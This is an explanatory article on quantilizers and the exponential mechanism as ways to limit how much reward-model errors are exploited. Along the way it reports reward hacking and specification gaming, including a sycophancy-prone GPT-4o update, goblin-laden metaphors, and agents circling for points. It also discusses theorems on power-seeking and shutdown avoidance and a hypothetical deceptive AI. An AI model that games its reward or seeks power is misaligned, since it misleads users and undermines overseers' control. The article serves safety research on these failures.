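# Randomized Action Selection as a Limit on Exploiting Reward Model Errors

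## Reward model errors, and why an agent might choose at random

Randomized action selection is a family of methods for limiting how much a wrong score can harm an AI system's behaviour. Many AI systems score the possible actions and take the one with the highest score. When the scores come from a model fitted to data, some are wrong, and a system that searches hard for high scores tends to choose actions whose scores are too high. Choosing at random among several high-scoring actions gives up some performance, but it prevents any single wrong score from determining what the system does.

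The scores usually come from a reward model, a learned function that takes an action or an answer and returns a number meant to reflect what people want. For language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the more helpful one, and developers fit the reward model so that the marked answer tends to score higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) sets out the usual method, in which the difference between the two scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a first score that is higher by 2 gives about 0.88. Developers then use the scores to train the language model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company has the language model write responses to a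 prompt, rates them with its reward signals, and updates the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

The true reward is the real value of an action, which the reward model only estimates. A fairly harmless case from OpenAI shows the two coming apart. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that signal tended to favour answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. The creatures then spread to answers written without the Nerdy prompt. (OpenAI speaks of a reward signal, which need not be a learned model, but the mechanism is the same either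 way.)

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models with no training on the task received high observed reward but did poorly on hidden safety objectives, and that reinforcement learning did not correct these failures.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) treats this rule, "arg max", as the simplest model of optimization. The rule has a weakness even when the reward model has no systematic bias.

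Suppose two answers both have a true quality of 0.5, and the reward model independently gives each a score of 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Each score is right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.6 three times out of four, so it averages 0.55. Choosing the answer with the top score therefore partly selects for errors that overrate an answer. With ten such answers, the top score is almost always 0.6.

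Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes it for experiments that compare several treatments, where the treatment with the highest estimate tends to do worse than that estimate predicts. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the effect from Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the average of the highest score is never lower than the highest average score.

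Making a model more accurate does not reliably prevent its errors from being exploited. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and the data come from randomly assigned treatments. The treatment that the model ranks highest has a predicted outcome comparable to the true optimum, but its actual outcome is zero. This happens because optimizing moves the decision to a region where the model performs much worse than it did on the data. The same shift occurs when training moves a language model toward answers for which human labels are scarce, where the learned reward may extrapolate badly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this the reward-model generalization gap.

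*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) proves a bound on what the maximizer can lose. Write f for the true reward, g for the score, x* for the truly best action and x̂ for the action with the highest score. Then, in slightly simplified form,

f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of [f(x*) − g(x)] + max over x of [g(x) − f(x)].

The first term stays small as long as the model scores at least one good action about right. The second is the largest overestimate of any action in the set, however obscure that action is. The agent can therefore tolerate many underestimates, but a single large overestimate can lead it to choose a bad action.

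### An example with 10,000 answers

A policy gives each available action a probability. The base policy, π0, is the trusted policy a method starts from. For a language model, it is normally the model before reward training. For other agents, it might be human behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute of Jessica Taylor's work, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. Harm is the damage from an action that the score leaves out, measured as a non-negative number. In Taylor's example, an agent is asked to make money on the stock market, and its objective has no penalty for causing a crash.

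Suppose the base policy gives 10,000 different answers to a prompt, all equally likely. Their true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1. For 9,999 of them, the score equals the true quality and the harm is 0. The remaining answer has quality 0 and harm 1, but a corrupted score of 1.

Under the base policy, the average quality is 0.5 and the expected harm is 1 in 10,000. A maximizer finds two answers tied for the highest score, the best one and the corrupted one. If it breaks the tie in favor of the corrupted one, it gives the harmful answer every time. In the bound above, the first term is then 0 and the second is 1, and the maximizer's actual loss is also 1.

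If the agent instead picks at random among the hundred highest-scoring answers, it chooses the corrupted answer one time in a hundred. Nearly all of the other 99 are excellent.

An agent designed to distrust suspiciously high rewards can still do badly. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) examined an agent of roughly this kind, which uses observed rewards only as evidence about the true ones. Without further information, it still settles on one favourite state, which may be corrupt. They proved that in some environments, with as few as two corrupt states, such an agent does almost as badly as any agent could. They argued for randomness by analogy with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on typical inputs but very slow on a few. Shuffling the input first means that nobody can reliably supply one that makes it slow.

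Everitt and colleagues note that randomizing would achieve nothing if corrupt states were distributed at random. It helps because, in practice, the corrupt states tend to be the ones a reward-maximizing agent chooses.

### Measuring the distance from the base policy

How much protection the agent gets depends on how far its policy has moved from the base policy, which can be measured in several ways. For example, suppose the base policy chooses action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and the new policy chooses each half the time.

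- **Ratio cap.** This is the largest factor by which a method can raise any action's probability above its base probability. B has gone from 0.1 to 0.5, a factor of 5, and A has become less likely, so a method that produces this policy needs a ratio cap of at least 5. The logarithm of the cap is the maximum divergence, here about 1.61.
- **KL divergence.** This is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between new and base probabilities. Here it is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51.
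- **Total variation.** This is the most by which the two policies can differ in the probability they give to any event. The event "the agent chooses B" has probability 0.5 under one and 0.1 under the other, so the total variation is 0.4.

The measures differ sharply for rare actions. Suppose the base policy chooses B once in 10,000 times and the new policy chooses it once in 100. The KL divergence is about 0.04 and the total variation about 0.01, so the two policies look nearly identical by those measures. But the ratio of the new probability of B to the old one is 100, and if B is the only harmful action, expected harm is also 100 times higher.

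If no action becomes more than 100 times as likely, expected harm cannot grow more than 100 times, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. Total variation limits the increase only if the worst possible harm has a limit. A total variation of 0.01 can add up to 0.01 to expected harm if the worst case is 1, but up to 10,000 if the worst case is a million. KL divergence is an average, so a huge ratio on a very unlikely action barely affects it.

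The maximizer that always gives the corrupted answer is far from the base policy by any of these measures, with a ratio of 10,000, a KL divergence of about 9.2 and a total variation of 0.9999.

### Which errors?

No rule for choosing actions performs well under every possible error. Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing any world with a second one in which every true reward is reversed and the corruption exactly hides the reversal. The agent observes the same rewards in both, so it acts the same way in both, and whatever it gains in one world it gives up in the other. Its worst-case loss is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. One of their examples is a house robot that gets maximum reward in the shower because the water short-circuits its sensor. The robot could bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the cake reward is the corrupt one.

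Any guarantee therefore has to assume something about the errors. The simplest assumption is that the reward model has **one corrupted value**, a score for a single action that is badly wrong for whatever reason, as in the 10,000-answer example. Everitt and colleagues allow several corrupt states but limit their number. They don't limit the size of each error, because in cases like the shower the observed reward can be at its maximum while the true reward is zero.

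A different assumption is that errors are **small on average under the base policy**. A developer can approximately check this by drawing answers from the base policy and comparing their scores with careful human judgments. In the example, the average error is 0.0001, and a test on a thousand random answers would miss the corrupted one about nine times in ten. A small average error doesn't rule out a large error on a particular rare action. An average error of 0.01 leaves room for a hundred answers as badly wrong as the corrupted one.

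Which outputs a reward model misjudges can matter more than how large its errors are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small numerical example with two faulty reward functions, each with a largest overestimate of 0.9. The first overrates outputs that are rare under the base policy. As optimization pressure grew, true reward rose from 0.3085 to about 0.666, then fell to 0.398 at a strong setting. The second has its largest overestimate on an output that is already common under the base policy, and true reward fell from the start. Even a method restricted to a bounded family of policies reached a true reward of only about 0.042, with a score of 0.870. Staying near the base policy protects well only against errors on outputs that policy rarely produces.

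Randomization has the most trouble with errors that many actions share. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Answer length can work the same way, as mentions of goblins did. OpenAI suspected a similar problem after an April 2025 update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI wrote can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

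Randomizing doesn't help when the highest-scoring answers all owe their scores to the same error. In a modified version of the example, 1,000 of the 10,000 answers contain an apology, apologies have nothing to do with quality, and every answer with an apology gets a score of 1. An agent that picks at random from the thousand highest-scoring answers will apologize almost every time, and the average quality of its answers will be about 0.5, no better than the base policy. Everitt and colleagues give a version in which many different actions lead to one corrupt state, so an action picked at random will most likely lead there too.

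### Worse than what?

A guarantee also needs a baseline. One option is to limit how much worse the agent can be than the base policy. In the original example, the maximizer that breaks the tie the wrong way does 10,000 times the base policy's expected harm. Quantilizers, which sample from the base policy restricted to the top-scoring fraction of actions, limit this multiple. The limit is reassuring only if the base policy is safe enough. If the base policy does harm one time in ten, for example, a tenfold limit still allows harm every time.

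The other question is how much worse errors in the scores can make the agent. With correct scores, the maximizer gives the best answer and does no harm. Corrupting one score out of 10,000 lowers its quality from 1 to 0 and makes harm certain. Differential privacy addresses this kind of sensitivity by limiting how much a change in one input can alter the probability of any outcome. But low sensitivity isn't enough to prevent harm, because an agent that ignored its scores and always gave the harmful answer would have no sensitivity to them.

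Everitt and colleagues use a stricter measure, regret, which compares the agent with one that knows the true rewards from the start. An agent that followed the base policy would do perfectly on the other two comparisons because its behaviour does not depend on the scores. But its answers would have an average quality of 0.5 when an answer of quality 1 was available, and regret includes that difference.

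## Quantilizers: a limit on how much likelier any action can become

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while working at MIRI, in posts from September 2015 and January 2016 and in a 2016 workshop paper. The discussion site LessWrong lists the posts in *Quantilization*. A quantilizer ranks actions by score and keeps the top ones until they account for a fraction q of the base policy's probability. It then samples from those actions in proportion to their probability under the base policy. With q = 1 it follows the base policy, and as q shrinks toward 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions the base policy might take.

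The fraction q is a share of the base policy's probability, not of the number of actions. Suppose the base policy takes action A 10% of the time, B 20% and C 70%, and A has the highest score and C the lowest. With q = 0.25, all of A fits into the top fraction, so its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. That leaves room for only 0.15 of B's 0.2, so B's probability rises to 0.15/0.25 = 0.6, rather than the 0.8 it would reach if all of it fit. C's probability falls to 0.

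No action a can ever get more than π0(a)/q, so the ratio cap is 1/q. Everything that quantilizers guarantee follows from this cap.

### Why harm grows by a factor of at most 1/q

Write Q for the quantilizer's policy and h(a) for the harm of action a. Then

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ (π0(a)/q) h(a) = (1/q) × Σ π0(a) h(a).

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the last sum is the base policy's. The middle step requires only that harm be non-negative. According to MIRI, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times the base policy's when q = 0.1 and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

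Taylor also proved that no policy with the same guarantee has a higher average score. Suppose a policy P keeps expected harm to at most 1/q times the base level for every possible harm function. If only action a does harm, in the amount of 1, the expected harm is P(a) under P and π0(a) under the base policy, so P(a) can be at most π0(a)/q. This holds for every action a, so P has the same ratio cap as the quantilizer.

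The quantilizer is the policy with the highest average score under that cap. If P gives some probability to an action while a higher-scoring one is still below its cap, moving probability from the worse action to the better one raises the average score. This improvement is always possible until the best actions are all at their caps and the rest have zero probability, which is how the quantilizer assigns probability.

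The proof requires the guarantee to hold for every harm function, which in effect assumes that the designer knows nothing about which actions are harmful. A designer who knew that certain actions were safe could let the agent take them more often than the cap allows.

### The same rule from small average errors

Taylor's January 2016 post derives quantilizers by assuming a limit on the score's average error. The score g(a) may differ from the true reward f(a) for some actions, but the average of |g(a) − f(a)| under the base policy is at most k. The agent picks a policy, and then an adversary who knows the policy, but not which action the agent will draw from it, picks the worst f that fits this assumption.

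The adversary gains nothing by making any action better than its score, so all the error goes into overestimates. The most damaging place for it is the action whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor. Call that factor R. An overestimate of k/π0(a) on that one action uses up the whole allowance, and it costs the policy P(a) × k/π0(a) = kR. The policy can therefore guarantee a true reward of

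(average score under P) − kR.

By the argument above, the quantilizer with q = 1/R has the highest average score for any given R, so the agent only has to choose the q that maximizes the average score of the top fraction, minus k/q. Taylor also lets the agent do nothing, with a value of 0, so it acts only when the guarantee is positive.

This derivation shows why the agent has to randomize. If the agent always takes one action, the adversary can concentrate all the error on that action. If the base policy takes that action one time in 10,000, then R is 10,000, and an average error of 0.0001 is enough to cancel a score of 1.

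### What one corrupted value can do

The effect of a single wrong score can be calculated directly from the definition, though it is not one of Taylor's theorems. Suppose an action b has base probability p, where p is no larger than q, and only b's score is wrong. If b's correct score puts it outside the top fraction, the quantilizer should never choose it, but a wrong score that puts it at the very top raises its probability to p/q. Any score high enough to put all of b in the top fraction has the same effect, however large the error, because p/q is the highest probability b can have.

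Action b gains probability only from the actions at the bottom of the top fraction, and every other action keeps the probability it had. The total variation distance between the policies with and without the error is therefore at most p/q. The same limit holds when an error lowers a good action's score.

Differential privacy asks for something else, a limit on the factor by which any probability can change. Here b's probability can go from 0 to p/q, and no finite factor turns zero into a positive number. The quantilizer therefore has no finite ε, even when its total variation is tiny. (It does satisfy a relaxed form of differential privacy that tolerates a small additive change, here p/q.)

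In the example with 10,000 answers, picking among the hundred highest-scoring ones is quantilizing with q = 0.01. The corrupted answer's 1% chance is 100 times its base rate, and no other answer does harm, so expected harm reaches the bound exactly. Other values of q give these results:

| q | Mean score | Chance of the corrupted answer | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
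| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.1% | 0.949 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1% | 0.985 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 100% | 0 |

The last row shows the maximizer that breaks the tie the wrong way. Lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises mean quality by 0.036 but makes harm ten times as likely. Whether the gain is worth the added risk depends on how bad the harm is, which the score does not measure.

If several actions are corrupted and their base probabilities add up to P, the quantilizer chooses one of them with probability at most P/q, or 1 if P/q is larger than 1. At q = 0.01, ten corrupted answers with base probability 0.0001 each would appear up to 10% of the time, and a hundred could fill the whole top fraction. A single action could also fill it if the base policy takes that action 2% of the time, so one wrong score can make the quantilizer choose that action every time.

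### Choosing q

Taylor's second derivation shows how to choose q when the average error k is known. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the top fraction q has an average score of 1 − q/2, and the guaranteed mean quality, 1 − q/2 − k/q, is largest at q = √(2k). In the example k is 0.0001, so the best q is about 0.014. The agent then picks among 141 answers, and the guaranteed mean quality is about 0.986.

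However, nobody knows k exactly. If the average error is 0.01 and the developer still uses q = 0.01, the guarantee falls to about zero. With q = 0.14, the best setting for that error, it would be about 0.86. A developer who is unsure about the error rate loses much less by setting q too high than too low.

Everitt and colleagues reach a similar rule by counting corrupt states. Their agent looks for states with an observed reward above some threshold, picks one uniformly at random and stays there. They assume that good states are plentiful, for example that at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of at least one half. If a share s of all states is corrupt, the best threshold is 1 − √s, and regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √s)². With 0.1% of states corrupt, this bound is about 0.06, while a maximizer's regret in the same environments can be close to 1. In the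 example, s is 0.0001, so the threshold is 0.99 and the agent picks from roughly the top hundred answers. Its regret is 0.015, within the bound of 0.02.

Some tasks give a more direct hint about how much score to give up. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets over and over, losing every race. Everitt and colleagues point out that the circling scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy. An agent that gave up that difference could choose at random from many ways to win.

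They also ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. Depending on the version, one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and earned an average true reward below 0.04 in every version. The quantilizing agent earned between 0.50 and 0.62 with two goal tiles and between 0.67 and 0.77 with four, about what one would expect from choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt one. The results varied a lot between runs because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile earns almost no true reward.

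With a single goal tile, the agent should earn about 0.45. It earned 0.38 with a threshold of 0.2, 0.13 with 0.5, and 0.05 with 0.8. The same two tiles pass all three thresholds, so the definition doesn't explain this difference, which probably comes from how the agent was implemented.

No choice of q helps when the score is high only if harm is high. In less extreme cases, as q shrinks, true reward typically rises at first and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the corresponding turning point in best-of-N and related methods the "hacking threshold".

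### When the score leaves out good things too

Taylor's harm bound treats whatever the score leaves out as a harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also allows for omitted benefits, by defining the true reward as the score plus a hidden reward that can be positive or negative. The base policy consists of human demonstrations, and their average hidden reward must be at least −k. Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but then has to show it in the demonstrations.

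**Hidden reward with an upper limit.** Suppose the hidden reward of an action can never exceed M but can be arbitrarily bad. The quantilizer then guarantees a true reward of at least

(average score of the top fraction) − k/q − M(1 − q)/q,

and with the right q, no other policy guarantees more. If M is 0, the score never underrates anything, and this is Taylor's result again.

A positive M weakens the guarantee quickly, because hidden gains in some demonstrations can offset hidden losses in others. Suppose 99% of demonstrated behaviour has a hidden reward of +1 and the other 1% has −99. The average is zero, so the demonstrations look fine. But if that 1% has the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 selects only that behaviour and gets a hidden reward of −99.

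Carey also shows that a policy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action that the demonstrations never contain. This counts against a common method of combining imitation with optimization by maximizing a weighted sum of the two. When actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, any exact action has probability zero under the demonstrations, so a method that selects a single action can have unlimited losses.

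**Hidden reward with a lower limit.** Now suppose the hidden reward can be arbitrarily good but never falls below −L. A maximizer then guarantees the highest score minus L, and an imitator, which just follows the demonstrations, guarantees their average score minus k. Quantilizing never guarantees more than the better of these two. With a highest score of 1, an average score of 0.5 and k = 0.1, the imitator guarantees 0.4. The maximizer guarantees 0.7 if L is 0.3, but −1 if L is 2. (Carey's theorem, as printed, puts every policy below both guarantees. The proof supports only the weaker claim given here, which is also the conclusion that Carey draws.)

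If the hidden reward has no limits, only imitation has a guarantee. Any other policy takes some action more often than the demonstrators did and another action less often. An adversary can put a huge hidden loss on the first action and a hidden gain on the second, sized so that the two cancel on average across the demonstrations. Since both can be arbitrarily large, there is no limit on how much the policy can lose.

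Carey's results look much worse for quantilizers than Taylor's second derivation, which also allows a true reward above the score. Taylor assumes a limit on the average size of the score's errors on the demonstrations, so a gain in one place cannot cancel a loss elsewhere, whereas Carey assumes a limit only on the net hidden reward. A developer who wants Taylor's guarantee therefore has to measure how far the score is from a careful judgment on each answer, not just check that the two agree on average.

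### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three standard simulated tasks, each with a changed reward so that the score and the true reward came apart.

| Task | Score given to the agent | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive a car out of a valley | How far right the car is at each step | Minus 1 for every step taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish |
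| Hopper: make a simulated robot hop forward | Average forward lean | Time upright plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | Points in the game | Points minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

The demonstrations were 901 human runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video Pinball. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the runs by score and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction q. An imitator learned from all the runs, and a reinforcement learning agent maximized the score.

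The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learning agent in all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed only the reinforcement learning baseline on all three.

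The pattern is also the reverse of what the theory suggests. Of the three tasks, the guarantee applies only to Video Pinball, because its hidden reward is a penalty and can never be positive. Quantilization worked best in Hopper, where the hidden reward has no such limit. This is probably because forward lean accompanied good performance in the human runs, so the runs with the most lean were also better than average.

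Carey names two sources of error that the theorems ignore. The quantilizer sees only a sample of the demonstrators' behaviour, and the network only approximates the runs it learns from. Small samples make both worse. The top 1% of the Hopper runs is about 38 runs, while the top 1% of the Video Pinball runs would be about four. (The paper is inconsistent about which values of q Carey tested. The methods section gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but the results include 0.1 and 0.01.)

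The experiments support quantilizing rather than maximizing a score known to be faulty. They give much weaker support for quantilizing rather than imitating, and with five training runs per setting, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Is a quantilizer just a weak maximizer?

One objection is that a quantilizer is equivalent to a maximizer with a tight limit on its output. If strategies are drawn from the base policy one after another, about one in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so an agent can specify a good strategy by giving the number of its draw. That takes about log2(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. A maximizer that can output only slightly more than this scores about as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base policy favours strategies with short descriptions, a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q matches the best short strategy. If the objection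 is right, doubts about whether limiting an AI's output makes it safe also apply to quantilizers.

But the two agents are equivalent only in the scores they reach, because the limited maximizer still picks one strategy with certainty. If it can specify the corrupted answer, it may give that answer every time, while the quantilizer gives it 1% of the time. The objection is sound for a base policy that spreads its probability over all short computer programs. A harmful program with a six-bit description might have a base probability of about 1 in 64. With q = 0.01, one high score could then make the quantilizer certain to choose that program.

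The number of bits matters more for how much computing power a quantilizer needs. The obvious way to build one is to draw about 1/q answers from a language model and keep the best. This method, called best-of-N, only approximates a true quantilizer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post, argues that it gives little optimization for the computing power it uses. A hundred samples give 6.6 bits and a million give only 20, so a developer might do better to use that computing power on a larger model. A commenter suggests training a second model on the selected answers, which would avoid the repeated sampling.

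The post also argues that quantilizers gain power only by giving up safety. A good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, and lowering q lets both become more likely. With enough samples, the model might imitate something non-human, such as a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist. The commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of AI system on tasks where the base policy is safe and the agent can succeed without filtering hard, and were never meant to make language models safer. The commenter considers an unsafe base policy a bigger danger than the filtering.

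Taylor proposed a variant called targeted-impact quantilization to soften this trade-off. According to MIRI, it requires low impact only in a restricted domain. The post could not identify how the variant differs from an ordinary quantilizer. LessWrong describes quantilizers in general as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Another worry is that an agent that only needs a good score might build a maximizer to do the work. MIRI replies that delegating to a maximizer is an action with a base probability, like any other. If a human would do it one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it at most one time in 10,000, no matter how high that action scores.

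### When the base policy is the problem

The harm bound is a multiple of the base policy's expected harm, which may be larger than it seems. Small choices can have large and unpredictable consequences, some very good and some very bad. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden effect of +100 and half have −100. The effects average to zero, but expected harm counts only the bad half, so it is 50. For q = 0.01, the bound then allows an expected harm of 5,000, which is no constraint because no action does more than 100.

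If the score is unrelated to these effects, they still cancel in the top fraction, and the quantilizer does no damage on average either. If high scores go along with the bad effects, the top fraction keeps the harm but loses the benefits that offset it. MIRI lists this, along with repeated decisions, among the cases where quantilizers behave poorly, and says further work is needed to find out whether some variant can fix it. Carey's theorem for unlimited hidden reward suggests that no general fix exists without some knowledge of the effects.

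Many versions of one bad plan can also fill the whole top fraction. Whether they do depends on the base policy. If every possible plan is equally likely under that policy, each extra version adds to the bad plan's total probability. Under a policy based on human behaviour, extra versions don't add probability, because they all share the small chance that a person would choose the plan at all.

Everitt and colleagues suggest sampling over sources of reward instead of plans. Their general quantilizing agent sorts states into non-overlapping groups, each of which supplies the reward for one policy. It picks a state at random and follows the policy for that state's group, so a thousand routes to one corrupt state count as one option. In their example, many actions lead to one corrupt state and only one action leads to a good state. Preferring high-scoring actions does not help there, but an agent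 that samples states ends up in the corrupt one only half the time. They describe the general version as unsuitable for practical use because it must first estimate the value of every possible policy.

### Power-seeking under a uniform base policy

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that many ways of making decisions, including quantilizing, tend to favour actions that keep options open. This result seems to undercut the case for quantilizers.

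The running example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once to a ghost, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. These three outcomes are assigned the values 10, 5 and 0 in one of six possible orders. A maximizer chooses to die in two of the six orders and to stay alive in the other four. A quantilizer with q = 2/3 that treats the three outcomes as equally likely picks at random between the best two. In the two orders where death is the worst outcome, it always survives. In the other four, it dies half the time, so no order makes it more likely to die than to survive.

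The theorem generalizes this count. Suppose the outcomes available after gaining power include n copies of those available without it. Then, for any set of values, at least n times as many reorderings favour gaining power as favour not gaining it. Staying alive, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown all tend to make more outcomes reachable, so n may be very large.

The proof assumes a uniform base policy, under which power-seeking is common because so many outcomes involve it. Taylor's harm bound still holds, but the base rate it multiplies is already high. If the base policy instead seeks power one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000, which is consistent with the theorem. The result is therefore an argument against uniform base policies more than against quantilizers.

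A safe base policy can still fail if operators use the agent carelessly. Suppose that one base action in a million is useful and safe, one in a million is useful but involves seizing power, and the rest achieve nothing. If the operators rerun the agent until something useful happens, half of the accepted results may be power grabs, even though each run was very unlikely to cause harm. The actions that accomplish the task therefore have to be safe when considered on their own, which is harder to check than whether the base policy is safe overall.

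### Why the quantilizer keeps the highest scores

Under Taylor's assumptions, also discarding the highest-scoring actions because they are the most suspicious lowers the mean score without improving the harm bound. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, sampling between the 90th and 99th percentiles gives a mean score of 0.945 and a ratio cap of about 11. Sampling from the top 9% gives the same ratio cap, and so the same harm bound, with a mean score of 0.955. An adversary who knew about the 99th-percentile cutoff would place the errors just below it.

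Always taking the action at the 99th percentile is worse still. It avoids the highest-scoring actions, but it gives one action a probability of 1. In the example with 10,000 answers, the ratio is then 10,000, the same as for the maximizer.

Discarding the highest-scoring answers helps when the designer knows that the errors are among them. In the example, discarding the top two removes the corrupted one, and picking from the next hundred gives a mean quality of about 0.995 with no harm. If the corrupted score had been 0.995 instead of 1, the same cutoff would have removed two good answers and kept the bad one.

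A designer who knew exactly how errors vary with the score could calculate the score at which expected true reward peaks and always choose an action with that score, without randomizing. But small mistakes about how common extreme errors are can change the result a great deal. A designer can also distrust actions for reasons other than a high score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers that look unfamiliar, and in its best-of-N tests this resisted reward hacking better than several methods that select less strongly for high scores.

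## The exponential mechanism: a limit on how much one reward value can matter

A quantilizer limits how likely any action can become, but one wrong score can still move an action from probability zero to that limit. The exponential mechanism, a selection rule from research on data privacy, prevents this by giving every action in the base policy a nonzero probability that rises smoothly with the action's score. A limited change in one score can therefore change any probability only by a limited factor.

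### Differential privacy and sensitivity

Differential privacy is a standard for releasing results based on personal data without revealing much about any one person. A randomized rule M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of outcomes,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

One record can multiply the probability of an outcome by about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, by about 2.7 at ε = 1, and by about 22,000 at ε = 10.

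*Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) introduces differential privacy with a survey method from 1965. Each person flips a coin before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question. On tails, they answer truthfully. On heads, they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. People whose true answer is yes therefore say yes 75% of the time, and everyone else says yes 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Nobody can infer much from a single yes, but the researchers can still estimate how common the trait is.

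A deterministic rule can satisfy the definition only if its output never depends on the data. Otherwise, for some dataset, changing one record raises an outcome's probability from 0 to 1. A maximizer whose choice depends on its scores therefore violates the definition.

The amount of randomness a rule needs depends on its sensitivity, Δ, the most a score can change when one input changes. Fioretto and colleagues give the example of an average age. If ages run from 0 to 100 and the dataset has n people, one person can shift the average by at most about 100/n. Without an upper limit on age, a single absurd entry could shift the average by any amount.

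Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced this approach in 2006, protecting numerical answers by adding random noise in proportion to the sensitivity. Adding noise works badly when the task is to choose an option. *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max* (Smith, 2023) gives the example of a seller whose customers would all pay up to 70 cents for a song. A price of 69 cents earns almost the maximum, but 71 cents earns nothing, so adding a little noise to the best price can eliminate all revenue. It is better to score every possible price and then choose randomly among those that score well.

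### How the mechanism chooses

McSherry and Talwar developed the exponential mechanism with auctions in mind in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2007). If no participant can affect the outcome much, none gains much by lying, and small groups gain little by colluding. The same reasoning is attractive for reward models, where a bad label or a single absurd score might take the place of the lie.

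Write g(a) for the score of action a. The mechanism chooses a with probability

P(a) = π0(a) × e^(g(a)/β) / Z, where Z is the sum of π0(b) × e^(g(b)/β) over all actions b.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature β sets how random the choice is. If two actions have the same base probability, the one whose score is higher by β is e, or about 2.7, times as likely to be chosen, and one whose score is higher by 5β is about 148 times as likely. As β shrinks toward 0, the agent approaches a maximizer, and as β grows, it approaches the base policy. Textbooks usually give all actions the same base probability, but *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the privacy guarantee is the same for any base policy.

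The blog post *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism* derives the rule from a poll on the best science-fiction book. One book has 50 votes and two others have 49. Always announcing the leader breaks differential privacy, because one extra vote could create a tie and raise a runner-up's chance of winning from zero to one half. Suppose one extra vote may change any book's probability of winning by at most a factor of 2. A book one vote behind then needs at least half the leader's probability. A book three votes behind needs at least an eighth, because three extra votes could bring it level and each can at most double its probability. Halving the probability for each vote a book is behind the leader gives the exponential mechanism with ε = ln 2.

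When all base probabilities are equal, an equivalent way to run the exponential mechanism is to add independent noise to each score and take the action with the highest noisy score. The noise is drawn from the bell-like Gumbel distribution and scaled by β.

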